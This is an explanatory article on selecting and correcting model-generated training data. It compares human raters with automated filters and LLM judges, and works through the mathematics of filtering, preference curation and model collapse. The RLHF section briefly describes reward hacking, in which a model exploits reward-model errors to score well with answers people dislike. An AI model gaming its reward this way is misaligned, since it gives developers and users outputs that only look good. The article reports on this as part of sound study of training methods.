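# Human Feedback and Automated Filtering in the Curation of Model-Generated Text

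## How model-generated text is selected and corrected

Large language models (LLMs) learn from text, and a growing part of that text comes from other LLMs. Developers use it because it costs less than human writing and is faster to produce. It also contains mistakes, vague questions and near-copies, so it needs curation, which means deciding which generated texts to keep and correcting some of them before they are used or become training data. Human raters, who may be crowd workers, experts or chatbot users, can do this. Automated filters can too, and they range from a one-line rule to another LLM prompted to act as a judge.

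Suppose a model writes 1,000 question-and-answer pairs for training a second model, and 400 of the pairs are wrong. Nobody yet knows which 400. Error rates like this have occurred in practice. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3 write over 52,000 task instructions, starting from 175 tasks that people had written. An expert checked 200 of the resulting examples and found a correct output in 58% of them. In 54%, the instruction, the input and the output were all valid. Some recent pipelines do a good deal better. For *X-Coder* (2026), a project on synthetic programming problems, a human audit of 150 tasks put the share of wrong reference solutions at 12.7%, and those solutions had already passed automated checks. (The tasks differ, so the two figures are not a measure of progress.)

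### Selection and correction

The simplest way to filter generated question-answer pairs is to keep or drop each one. In the German-law project *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a reviewer model compared each pair with its source statute and discarded it if the statute did not answer the question, the answer brought in outside law, or the pair repeated another one. The model kept 23,905 of 31,777 candidates. In several common tools for building synthetic data, a rejection is usually final, according to *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026).

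A perfect filter of this kind would leave the developer in the example with 600 good pairs and remove the other 400. That may be fine, but if the model made most of its mistakes on hard questions, most of the removed questions will be hard ones, and the second model will train on an easier set than the developer intended.

Ranking is the next option. The developer could score all 1,000 pairs and keep the top 500, or could have the model write several answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. The second method is usually called best-of-N sampling, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) discuss it in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A rater can also rank just two answers, and the record of which one the rater preferred is a preference label. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries.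 When asked who the South African president was, one model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer.

Selection means keeping, dropping or ranking text without changing it, while correction changes the text or its label. Relabeling a pair keeps the question and replaces the answer. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) did this by asking three commercial LLMs for the correct label, rather than whether the existing one was right, and taking the majority vote. A person then reviewed a sample of 500 of the inconsistent items. *Self-Instruct* (2022) similarly used a stronger model to regenerate the output of every example. GPT-3 performed 10% better after training on the new outputs than after training on the old ones.

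Human reviewers sometimes edit the generated text itself. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a toolkit for testing LLM judges in which human reviewers can accept, edit or reject each generated item and its score. *DisastQA* (2026), a question-answering benchmark on disaster management, involved much heavier editing. The paper reports that 15–20% of the model's drafts contained factual inaccuracies and that experts rewrote between 80% and 100% of the open-ended reference answers.

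A curator can also comment on a text and leave the rewriting to a model. A model can write the comment too. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answer against a written principle, such as whether the answer encourages violence. It then revises the answer and repeats the process with another principle. Lambert explains the method step by step in *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models.

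Relabeling or editing a pair takes more knowledge than dropping it, because the curator has to know the right answer, not just see that the given one is wrong.

### People and programs

Who can judge model-generated text depends on the task. The Self-Instruct researchers did not think ordinary crowd workers could judge a computer program or a translation out of formal logic, so they had the people who wrote each instruction judge the answers to it. Users of deployed chatbots also give feedback, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) covers this feedback among other sources of data.

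Automated filters usually run in sequence. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), lists typical stages: removing near-duplicates, discarding text that a reference model rates as very improbable, checking the format, and scoring what remains with a reward model or a judge. Even crude early filters can be useful. In Self-Instruct, one rule removed any new instruction that overlapped too much with an existing one, and another excluded instructions containing words such as "image" or "graph", since GPT-3 could not process pictures.

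Other filters are trained models. A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort texts into classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. A reward model learns from preference labels to score a text. An LLM judge is a general model with a grading prompt. *DKL* (2026), a study of how to teach models new knowledge, used a judge to rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and kept only those that scored 10. Some grading prompts include a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Lambert's lecture gives an example for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The rubric lists "Exactly five distinct artifacts" as a hard rule and engaging language as a softer principle.

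An exact check has a definite answer: the program passes its tests or it fails, and the proof is valid or it is not.

Reward models and LLM judges get their standards from people. A reward model's preference labels traditionally come from human raters, and an LLM judge learns from human writing and, in most cases, human feedback. Even when another model supplies the labels, that model's standards came from people. If the original raters shared a blind spot, the filter may well have it too and will apply it to every text it scores. An exact check avoids this problem because running a program doesn't require anyone's opinion, but it can give the wrong result if the test is wrong. The X-Coder audit also covered the expected outputs in the generated tests, and 12.7% of those outputs were wrong.

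### Where curation enters training

Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The curation described here matters most in later stages.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including any wrong ones the curator fails to remove before training starts. If 50 of 400 wrong answers remain, the model learns from those 50 as readily as from the good ones.

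Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, as Liu and colleagues point out, so raters compare pairs of answers and developers fit a reward model to the results. The standard formula is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) is the score that the reward model gives to answer A, and the function σ converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers A. If the scores are equal, this probability is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A leads by 1 point and about 95% if A leads by 3. The model is fitted by looking for scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding 10 to both scores does not change this probability, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself.

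The formula also assumes that every rater applies the same standard. Liu and colleagues describe a common fix, which is to multiply the difference by a reliability number for each rater. If A leads by 2 points, a careful rater with a reliability of 1 has an 88% chance of choosing A, while a careless rater with a reliability of 0.25 has a 62% chance.

Once the reward model exists, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The reward model is only an estimate, so training can drive the language model towards answers that exploit its errors, a problem known as reward hacking. Typical symptoms are repetitive or wordy answers that score well but that people dislike. To limit this, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In supervised fine-tuning, a filter's mistake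 lets through one bad example, but in reinforcement learning the language model can learn to produce more text of the kind the filter gets wrong.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with a model that compares answers. The term comes from the Constitutional AI work, which Lambert calls the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. The rest of the procedure can stay the same, so the open question is how closely the model's preferences match people's.

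Exact checks can also supply the reward, a method usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts a mathematics or coding problem, a program checks the result, and the reward is typically 1 or 0. This removes most of the noise in the labels, but successes may be rare, which leaves the model little to learn from. Liu and colleagues regard the method as a complement to RLHF because a program cannot verify qualities such as tone or helpfulness.

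### Measuring the result

Suppose the developer now runs a filter over the 1,000 pairs, and the outcome is as follows.

| | Wrong pairs | Correct pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter drops | 360 | 90 | 450 |
| Filter keeps | 40 | 510 | 550 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of pairs removed by the filter that are wrong, here 360 of 450, or 80%. Recall is the share of all wrong pairs that the filter removes, here 360 of 400, or 90%. Filtering lowers the error rate from 40% to about 7%, but it also removes 90 correct pairs. Mathematical work on filtering mostly uses keep rates instead, which are the shares of correct and of wrong examples that a filter keeps, here 85% and 10%. Precision and recall both change if the aim is to find correct pairs, so it helps to check which class a paper counts as the target.

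In practice, filters trade precision against recall. For *RARE* (2026), a benchmark for document search, eight researchers judged 480 items that an LLM filter had also judged. At one stage the filter had a recall of 89.6% and a precision of 57.5%, so over two-fifths of what it rejected was sound. The team accepted this because a flawed question damages a benchmark more than a missing one. Because they sampled passed and failed items in equal numbers, recall would differ in a set with another mix. The DKL filter had a recall of about 71% on the ill-formed pairs that people had identified.

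Agreement with a reference label is the share of items on which a curator and a trusted source give the same verdict. The filter in the table agrees with the truth on 870 pairs, or 87%. Raw agreement can mislead when errors are rare. A clinician who audited 60 synthetic medical items for *MeditronFO* (2026) found factual errors in 6 of them, so a judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with the clinician 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The two LLM judges in that study each caught 3 of the 6 errors, with kappas of 0.23 and 0.29. Six errors is a small sample, but a filter that misses half of them is a poor safeguard for medical data.

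*PADMÉ* (2026) is about synthetic preference labels for testing the programs that evaluate AI agents. Filtering raised the labels' match with the majority vote of three human annotators from 73.3% to 84.6%. It also raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, from 0.47 to 0.69.

Diversity is how much the examples in a dataset vary. Researchers estimate it from shared wording or from numerical representations of meaning, and van Duijn and colleagues warn that each method captures only part of it. A filter can improve correctness and still do harm if it leaves 550 versions of the same easy question. Loss of diversity is also part of model collapse, in which models trained on model-generated data get worse.

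Finally, downstream performance is how well a model does on held-out tests after training on the curated data. It is the most direct measure and the most expensive, since each measurement requires a training run. Its results can also differ from those of the other measures. GPT-3 scored 6.8 on a test of unfamiliar tasks before training on the Self-Instruct data and 39.9 afterwards, even though barely half of the examples were fully valid. Conversely, in *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026), a study of question-and-answer data made from recorded speech, four LLM judges and six human experts ranked four versions of the corpus in the same order, but the higher-ranked versions did not make retrieval more accurate.

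### Who should do the curating

Many researchers treat human judgement as the standard, which filters can only approximate. A reward model is meant to predict what people would prefer, and the studies above scored their filters against human labels. Liu and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard but grant that it is expensive and hard to scale. The DisastQA team listed many faults in model drafts and concluded that the output was not reliable enough without human refinement.

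Others argue that automated filters are good enough on most tasks and better than human review on some. In *BioGraphletQA* (2026), a human expert gave consistently high scores to the biomedical question-and-answer pairs that an LLM filter had accepted, and low scores to those it had rejected. Some filters use exact checks, which do not approximate human judgement. Lambert thinks synthetic data has "largely won" for the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. He dates the change to the arrival of models as capable as GPT-4, and says earlier models were too unreliable to supervise data. Failures of older filters are therefore weak evidence about current ones.

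People and programs make different kinds of errors, which is a reason to divide the work between them. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias. Averaging over many raters reduces noise, but asking the same biased judge repeatedly does not reduce its bias. On this view, programs should handle most of the text, and people should take the hard cases and look for systematic errors. In X-Coder, for example, a human audit traced 94% of the wrong test labels to tests with empty expected outputs, and the team then wrote a rule that removes such cases automatically. It is much less clear how much of the work should go to people, and Lambert notes that no study has mapped the balance across all domains.

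## Mathematical results on filtering generated data

How accurate a curator has to be depends on how bad the generated data is. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) worked out the relationship for a simple case using three numbers: the generator's error rate p, which is the share of generated examples with wrong labels, and the shares of correct and wrong examples that the filter keeps, φ (phi) and ψ (psi) respectively.

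The model describes any filter, whether a crowd worker, a reward model or a unit test, by a pair of keep rates, so the result applies equally to human raters and automated filters.

### One round of filtering

Pick one generated example at random. The chance that it is wrong and survives the filter is pψ, and the chance that it is correct and survives is (1 − p)φ. Wrong examples therefore outnumber correct ones in the filtered data when

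pψ > (1 − p)φ.

Adding pφ to both sides gives p(φ + ψ) > φ, and dividing by φ + ψ gives

p > φ/(φ + ψ) = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

The right-hand side is the breakdown point. Feng and colleagues proved that if the generator's error rate is below this point, a model trained on unlimited filtered data becomes as accurate as any model could be, and if the error rate is above it, the trained model gets everything wrong. The change is abrupt because the labels in their analysis are yes or no, so every wrong label gives the same wrong answer. With enough data, the trained model learns the majority answer.

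Without a filter, φ and ψ are both 1 and the breakdown point is 0.5. Throwing examples away at random leaves it at 0.5, since the two keep rates are still equal. A perfect filter has a ψ of 0 and a breakdown point of 1.

Suppose the developer with 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, 400 of them wrong, can choose between a cheap automated filter and a careful human rater. The keep rates in this example are invented.

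| | φ | ψ | Correct pairs kept | Wrong pairs kept | Error rate afterwards | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 | 1 | 600 | 400 | 40% | 0.50 |
| Cheap filter | 0.9 | 0.3 | 540 | 120 | 18% | 0.75 |
| Careful human | 0.95 | 0.1 | 570 | 40 | 7% | about 0.90 |

The human rater lets through 80 fewer errors, and whether that is worth the money depends on how much an error costs. But the generator's error rate of 0.4 is below all three breakdown points, so with unlimited data even the unfiltered pairs would be enough. The choice matters much more if the generator is wrong 80% of the time. That error rate is above the cheap filter's breakdown point, and the filter would keep 180 correct pairs and 240 wrong ones, while the human would keep 190 correct and 80 wrong.

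The formula also doesn't include how much data is left after filtering. A filter that keeps 9% of correct pairs and 3% of wrong ones has a breakdown point of 0.75, the same as the cheap filter, but it would leave the developer with 66 pairs instead of 660.

Unlimited data is one of three large assumptions. The second is that the trained model is a linear classifier, which separates two overlapping clouds of points with a flat boundary. The third is that the filter's decision on one example does not depend on what happens to any other. Removing near-duplicates breaks this assumption, and so does ranking all the pairs and keeping the top 500. Real mistakes also don't follow two fixed rates.

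When Feng and colleagues simulated the same linear set-up with limited data, the filters ranked in the same order, and a perfect filter did as well as clean data. Oddly, models trained on about 10,000 of the examples passed by one weak filter did better than models trained on more of them.

### Tests on eigenvalues and news summaries

The paper also reports tests of the idea on two tasks that don't meet the assumptions. In the first, a transformer (the type of network behind LLMs) learned from 200,000 solved examples to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space, and standard software can compute them, so every answer can be checked exactly.

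The model proposed 50 candidate answers for each matrix, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 1% of the truth. The best of the 50 was correct 60.4% of the time. The candidate the model rated most probable was correct only 19.2% of the time, slightly less often than a single attempt (20.2%). The model could therefore often produce a correct answer, but its probability ratings did not reliably identify it.

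They then trained new models on the generator's answers. Without a filter, the new model was worse than the generator even when trained on 10 million examples, 50 times the generator's own training set. A perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy. The researchers also tried filters that kept every correct answer and a set share of the wrong ones. With these, the new model overtook the generator at a breakdown point of around 0.65, where the filter still kept about 54% of the wrong answers.

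Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, in line with the theory. But the generator's accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 0.80, so the match is loose. One likely reason is that the wrong eigenvalues do not all err in the same direction, and many are nearly correct. Nearly half of the generator's answers were off by 1% to 2%, and a model can still learn something from those.

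The second task was news summarization with Llama-2, a Meta model from 2023. The researchers trained it on one-eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. They scored each generated summary by how many words it shared with the professional one, a measure called Rouge-1, and kept the best 12.5%. A model trained on this selection scored higher than one trained on all the professional summaries.

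This result does not show how to reduce the need for human writing, because the selection relied on a human summary for every article. The selection also used the same measure as the final test, which gave the selected data an advantage.

Two other filters did not use the human summaries. Each kept the summaries that a language model scored as most likely. Filtering with Llama-3 worked about as well as random selection, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator. When Llama-2 filtered its own output, the selected data produced a model better than the generator. The researchers suggest that Llama-2 tended to select examples that were easy to learn from, and that Llama-3's selections were less closely related to the quality of Llama-2's summaries. The breakdown points they measured for the filters were consistent with these results.

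So a model's skill at a task is a poor guide to how well it filters another model's attempts, and the keep rates have to be measured on a sample of the actual data. The same may well be true of human experts, though the paper did not test any.

### How strict a filter should be

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, extended the theory to limited data and to filters that choose examples by difficulty as well as correctness. Keeping hard examples works best when the generator and the filter are both excellent and data is plentiful, while keeping easy ones works better when the generator is poor but the filter is excellent.

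They also compared keeping a few hard examples with keeping everything, in simulations that varied the amount of data and the quality of the generator. Keeping a few hard examples worked better in only one of the four cases, when data was plentiful and the generator was strong. In the other three, keeping everything worked better.

They use this to explain conflicting results on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. On the full 2024 competition, the model Qwen2.5-32B rose from 16.5% to 56.7% after training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, but only to 50.2% after training on 114,000 less selective ones. On the hardest questions, a different set of 1,000 examples gave 28.4% and a set of a million gave 64.9%. They argue that the model was already strong on most of the competition, where a small, selective set was enough, but weak on the hardest part, where it needed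 more data. The explanation fits, but it came after the results, and the training sets differed in more than size.

Strictness can also backfire even when the filter never makes a mistake. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied a model that predicts a number from several inputs, with an exact check that accepts a generated answer only if it is within a set distance of the truth. If training updates the whole model and the answers vary enough, the error left over from the original model falls with the fourth power of this limit, so halving the limit cuts that error to about one-sixteenth, as long as enough answers still pass.

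The result is different if training updates only part of the model, which developers often do to save computing power. As the filter's limit tightens, the error first falls and then rises again. The frozen part of the model still makes its old mistakes, which act as noise in the training data, and a stricter limit leaves fewer examples to average out that noise.

Sheen and Zhou also found that some randomness in the generated answers reduces error. When a model generates answers with almost no randomness, a strict check passes mainly those to questions the model already got right, and training on them teaches it little. With more randomness, some answers happen to cancel out the model's mistake, and the check selects them. Too much randomness raises the error again. Because the check in this analysis measures every error exactly, the results apply better to exact checks than to human raters.

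### Repeated rounds and model collapse

Developers often repeat the cycle of filtering generated data, training a new model on it, and using that model to generate the next batch. Repeating the cycle without filtering can lead to model collapse. Feng and colleagues use this term for any case in which a model trained on generated data is worse than the model that generated the data. Other researchers use it to mean that the outputs lose variety until they are all nearly the same. Either kind of collapse can occur without the other.

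Model-generated data can lose variety through chance alone. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are of some unusual but valid kind. A sample of 200 answers has a 13% chance of containing none of them. A model trained on such a sample may stop producing answers of that kind, and later models trained on its output would then have no examples to learn from.

Filtering in every round can correct errors that a single round cannot. If a generator is wrong 80% of the time and a filter keeps 90% of correct answers (φ = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (ψ = 0.3), the kept data is still mostly wrong after one round. But if each new model reproduces the proportions in its training data rather than learning only the majority answer, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by φ/ψ, which is 3. The odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, then to 9:4 and 27:4, so after three rounds 87% of the answers are correct.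 Under this assumption, the breakdown point no longer matters, because the filter only has to keep correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same condition for reinforcement learning. They considered a model that answers the same question repeatedly and receives a reward of 1 or 0 from an imperfect check. If p is now the share of wrong answers to that question, it changes over time according to

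dp/dt = −η(φ − ψ)p²(1 − p)²/s,

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except φ − ψ is positive, so the sign of φ − ψ settles the direction. If it is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is negative, they take over, and if it is zero, the model goes nowhere. The cheap filter scores 0.6 and the careful human 0.85, so both lead to the same end point and the human gets there sooner.

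The researchers tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when φ − ψ was positive and fell when it was negative. They list human labels, unit tests and LLM judges as sources of such noise, so the condition applies to all three.

This condition is easier to meet on average than for every question. The equation describes one question at a time, so a rater or judge with good overall keep rates can still teach the model wrong answers to questions where the rater or judge is consistently fooled. Reward hacking can also raise ψ during training, possibly above φ.

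Even successful training reduces the variety of a model's solutions. When a problem can be solved correctly in several ways, the model in the equations converges on the method it used most often at the start. This can happen even when the filter judges every answer correctly.

### When curators choose by preference

Much curation is a matter of preference, with no right or wrong answer. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) starts from how people choose among generated images. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, the user picks one to enlarge, and at least one public dataset consists of these picks. A later model may train on such a dataset, and the cycle repeats.

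In their mathematical version, the model produces K candidates, and a curator picks candidate x with probability

e^(r(x)) / (sum of e^(r) over all K candidates),

where r is the reward, or how much the curator likes a candidate. For two candidates, this is the same formula that developers use to fit a reward model. The next model learns to reproduce the picks exactly. If K is large, each round multiplies an output's share by e^(r(x)) divided by the current average of e^r.

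Suppose a model produces only two outputs, A and B, initially in equal numbers, and e^r is 1.5 for A and 1 for B. Each round then multiplies the odds of A by 1.5. The split goes from 50:50 to 60:40 after one round, 88:12 after five and 98:2 after ten, even though a curator shown one of each would pick A only 60% of the time.

The average of e^r rises from 1.25 to 1.49 over those ten rounds, while its variance falls by 93%. Ferbach and colleagues proved that this happens in general. The average rises by at least

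((K − 1)/K) × variance / e^(r*)

in each round, where r* is the highest reward that the first model could reach. The gain comes from the variety, and it uses the variety up. In the limit, only outputs with the highest reward remain. Showing the curator fewer candidates slows this down. With just two per choice, the same ten rounds would give a split of about 89:11.

When each output is picked from a large number K of candidates, t rounds of picking and retraining give the same result as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the starting model. So a company that trains on the outputs its users liked best is in effect running RLHF without fitting a reward model, and the penalty weakens with each round.

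The researchers illustrated the theory with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. When the reward was an image classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the model eventually generated only pictures of aeroplanes. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. The mix of classes still became more and more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A preference that seems neutral about content can skew generated text in the same way, for instance if raters like answers that sound confident.

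The usual remedy is to mix some original data into every round. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward still ends up above its starting level, and that the model stays within a fixed distance of the original data if the curated share of the training data is below 1/K, where K is the number of candidates. With four candidates, the limit is a quarter. This limit may be stricter than necessary in practice. In the CIFAR-10 test, a mixture with one-third curated pictures kept the classes roughly even.

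### Biased filters and narrow standards

The analysis of preferences involves only what the curator likes, with no correct answer. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied the case where there is a correct answer and the curator is slightly wrong about it. Their filter, which can be "a human or a better model", accepts a generated answer if it is close enough to the filter's estimate of the correct answer. Over many rounds, the model moves to that estimate, which they call the filter's knowledge centre.

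An invented example shows how this can mislead a developer. Suppose the true value is 10, the filter's estimate is 11, and the model starts at 8. If each round halves the distance between the model and the filter, the model moves to 9.5, 10.25, 10.625 and 10.81. Its error falls from 2 to 0.5 and 0.25, then rises to 0.625 and 0.81, approaching 1. A developer who stopped after two rounds would have a much better model than one who continued. A model that started at 10.5 would get worse from the first round.

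With an unbiased filter, the model keeps improving until it reaches the truth. A mildly biased filter gives early gains that level off or partly reverse, and a strongly biased one makes the model worse than it was at the start. Stricter filtering gets the model to its end point faster but does not change the end point. Yi and colleagues regard mild bias as the realistic case, and it probably applies to almost any human rater or LLM judge.

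Their experiments fit this pattern. They trained an image model on only 500 handwritten digits and then ran 40 rounds in which a filter kept the most realistic tenth of its output. On a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the model reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real digits. The filter had been trained on those 60,000 digits, so the improvement came from what it had learned from them. Filters trained on fewer real digits led to an early plateau or to worse images.

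In a test with a small language model that wrote news summaries, training on filtered summaries improved scores for several rounds before they levelled off, while training on unfiltered ones left scores about where they started. The filter compared the model's output with human summaries. Yi and colleagues note that their proofs cover only linear models with one true answer, and that a single true model may not exist for language.

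A filter can also make mistakes because its reference data is incomplete, even if that data is accurate. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, give the example of a hospital that cannot share patient records and so checks synthetic data against its own. The hospital will keep data that resembles its patients and discard realistic data about everyone else.

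Earlier work had found that developers can prevent collapse by keeping all the old data and adding each new batch to it. Qiao and colleagues proved that this protection fails if every new batch consists of the examples closest to one fixed target. The variance still shrinks to zero, though slowly. After t rounds it is proportional to t^(−ψ′), where ψ′ is a positive number that depends on how the selection works, not on the keep rate. If ψ′ were 0.5, for example, a tenth of the variance would be left after 100 rounds. The proof applies to any selection towards a fixed ideal, so it covers people who keep choosing the kind of text they like best as well as programs with limited reference data.

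The study covered only images, not text, and divided the real pictures unevenly among ten parties. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, two of three existing selection methods gave worse images than random choice. Their distances from the real images were 116 and 115, compared with 106 for random choice. All three methods beat random choice on a set of celebrity faces, so narrow selection does not always do harm this quickly. A method that combined information from all ten parties, without sharing the pictures, reduced the distance on CIFAR-10 to 71.

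### Curators who disagree

A team of human raters does not have one reward function, but in one mathematical model their disagreements do not preserve variety. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) allows raters to be inconsistent and to differ from each other, but treats these differences as random variation around a shared preference. The average preference then determines the outcome, and the generative model still converges to whatever scores highest.

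The end point is also fragile. If raters like outputs A and B equally, a 50:50 split persists, but an advantage of just 1% per round is enough for A to eventually take over completely. Almost any change in the pool of raters could therefore change the final model, unless the developer adds reference data. Zhao and colleagues' stability guarantee requires a reference share above 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of candidates, or 75% for four candidates. Ferbach and colleagues found the same threshold for the distance from the original data.

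Disagreement helps if it comes from groups with different tastes. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) uses two reward functions, where the first determines a fixed share q of the choices and the second determines the rest. Suppose people who like short answers make half of the choices and people who like long ones make the other half. If short answers become rare, the first group still fills its half of the training data with whatever short answers turn up, which makes them more common in the next round. The model settles on a mixture of short and long answers.

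When the groups' favourites are far apart, the mixture matches the groups' shares of the choices. In that case, the mixture is also the weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair compromise. This solution maximises the product of the groups' gains, with each gain raised to the power of that group's share.

The guarantee requires a large number of candidates. Outputs that neither group especially likes must also make up a smaller share in every round, and each group must clearly prefer its own favourites to the other group's. The guaranteed shares depend on leakage, which is how much one group's choices also promote the other group's favourites. If leakage is 10% in both directions and the groups have equal shares of the choices, each group's favourites end up with between 44% and 56% of the output. If a group's share of the choices is smaller than the leakage, the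 proof guarantees no minimum share for its favourites.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, with each reward function favouring a different class of picture. They measured variety by entropy, expressed here as the number of equally common classes that would give the same value. One reward function left the equivalent of 1.03 classes. Two with equal shares left 3.0 and five left 5.4, and the pictures also became more realistic. But when two reward functions split the choices 30:70, only 1.04 classes remained, compared with 2.2 at 40:60. The reward function with the 30% share therefore had almost no effect on the final model's variety, although under the idealised theory it would have accounted for 30% of the output.

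Falahati and colleagues ran a smaller test on text, in which GPT-2, an early language model, had to satisfy two preferences about answer length. The further apart the preferred lengths were, the more varied the answers stayed in length over repeated training. Length is a very simple preference, and it is unknown whether the result holds for preferences about style or argument.

All of these models assume that people's preferences stay the same while the generative model changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops that assumption. After each round, the user's preferences move partway towards the average features of the new model's outputs, and the user judges the next outputs by these changed preferences. Someone who reads a lot of chatbot prose may come to expect similar prose and then select more of it. Only human curators have this problem,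 since a fixed program applies the same standard in every round. Mixing in reference data gives the process a single equilibrium, but the paper leaves open how much of that data a developer would need to preserve a chosen level of diversity at the lowest cost.

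## Experiments on correcting or discarding generated examples

The curators in these mathematical models only select examples. Several research teams have also tested correction, mostly of labels that, unlike preference labels, have a right answer. Some of the experiments used a program in place of a human curator, which limits what those experiments can show about people.

### Variety and wrong labels

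Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, used GPT-3 to write training data for eight classification tasks, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, spotting clickbait headlines, naming the emotion in a tweet and telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Each prompt specified a type of text and a label, such as a film review with positive sentiment. The researchers generated 5,600 examples per dataset (6,922 for film reviews), trained the small language model BERT on them, and tested it on examples from the original datasets.

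GPT-3 tended to repeat itself. When asked for background sentences from medical papers, it wrote many that began "The purpose of this study was", which is how a paper states its objective. The researchers tried two ways to get more variety. One, logit suppression, lowers the probability of the 100 tokens that GPT-3 has used most often so far. The other is to raise the temperature T, which changes each token's probability p to

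p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens).

Suppose GPT-3 assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to two possible next words. A temperature of 0.3, the lowest in the experiment, reduces the less likely word's probability to less than 0.1%, while a temperature of 1.3, the highest, raises it to about 16%.

Both methods generally produced more varied text but also more wrong labels, because unlikely words are more likely to lead the text away from the prompt's instructions. On the grammar task, GPT-3's labels were right about half the time, no better than chance. Each method alone still improved the models trained on the text, but combining them helped little more than raising the temperature alone.

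### Replacing the labels

Chung and colleagues then replaced every wrong label in the generated data. This raised the trained models' accuracy by 14.4 percentage points when GPT-3 had used both methods for variety. The table shows the average gains over uncorrected data from the low temperature without logit suppression. (The figures in the right-hand column follow from the differences that the paper reports.)

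| | GPT-3's labels | All wrong labels replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method for variety | 0 | +6.0 points |
| Both methods | +9.4 points | +23.8 points |

Correction helped more than twice as much on varied data as on less varied data. On six of the eight tasks, replacing labels in some of the less varied datasets made the labels much more accurate but barely improved the trained model, because a model learns little from correct labels on near-copies of the same sentence.

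Checking 5,600 labels is a lot of work, so the researchers also tested a cheaper version. They took a sample of 90, 180 or 270 examples, obtained correct labels for those, and trained a simple classifier for each class to recognise its members. These proxy classifiers then scored all the other examples. The final score for class i was

w·sᵢ + (1 − w)·pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the proxy's confidence that the text belongs to class i, and sᵢ is 1 if the prompt had asked for that class and 0 otherwise. The weight w was 0.3. Each text received the label with the highest final score.

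Suppose a model was prompted for a joyful tweet, and the proxies score the result 0.2 for joy and 0.8 for sadness. The combined score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 for joy and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for sadness, so the label changes to sadness. If the sadness proxy had given only 0.6, the combined score for sadness would have been 0.42 and the label would have stayed joy. A new class must lead the requested one by more than 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, on the proxies' scores to replace it. This margin protects correct labels from a weak proxy but leaves some wrong ones in place.

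With 180 inspected examples, the models trained on the varied data overtook GPT-3 on average, when GPT-3 did the classification directly after seeing up to 18 examples. But on film reviews, where most of GPT-3's labels were already right, the proxies could make the labels worse. They also helped less on tasks with many classes. One task had 18 classes, so 180 inspected examples averaged only ten per class.

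A trained model replaced labels on seven of the tasks and GPT-3 did so on the eighth, so these figures do not measure what people can do. The trained models had learned from thousands of examples in the original datasets, so the figure of 180 leaves out most of the labelled data behind the result. A developer who already had that data would have little need for data generated by GPT-3.

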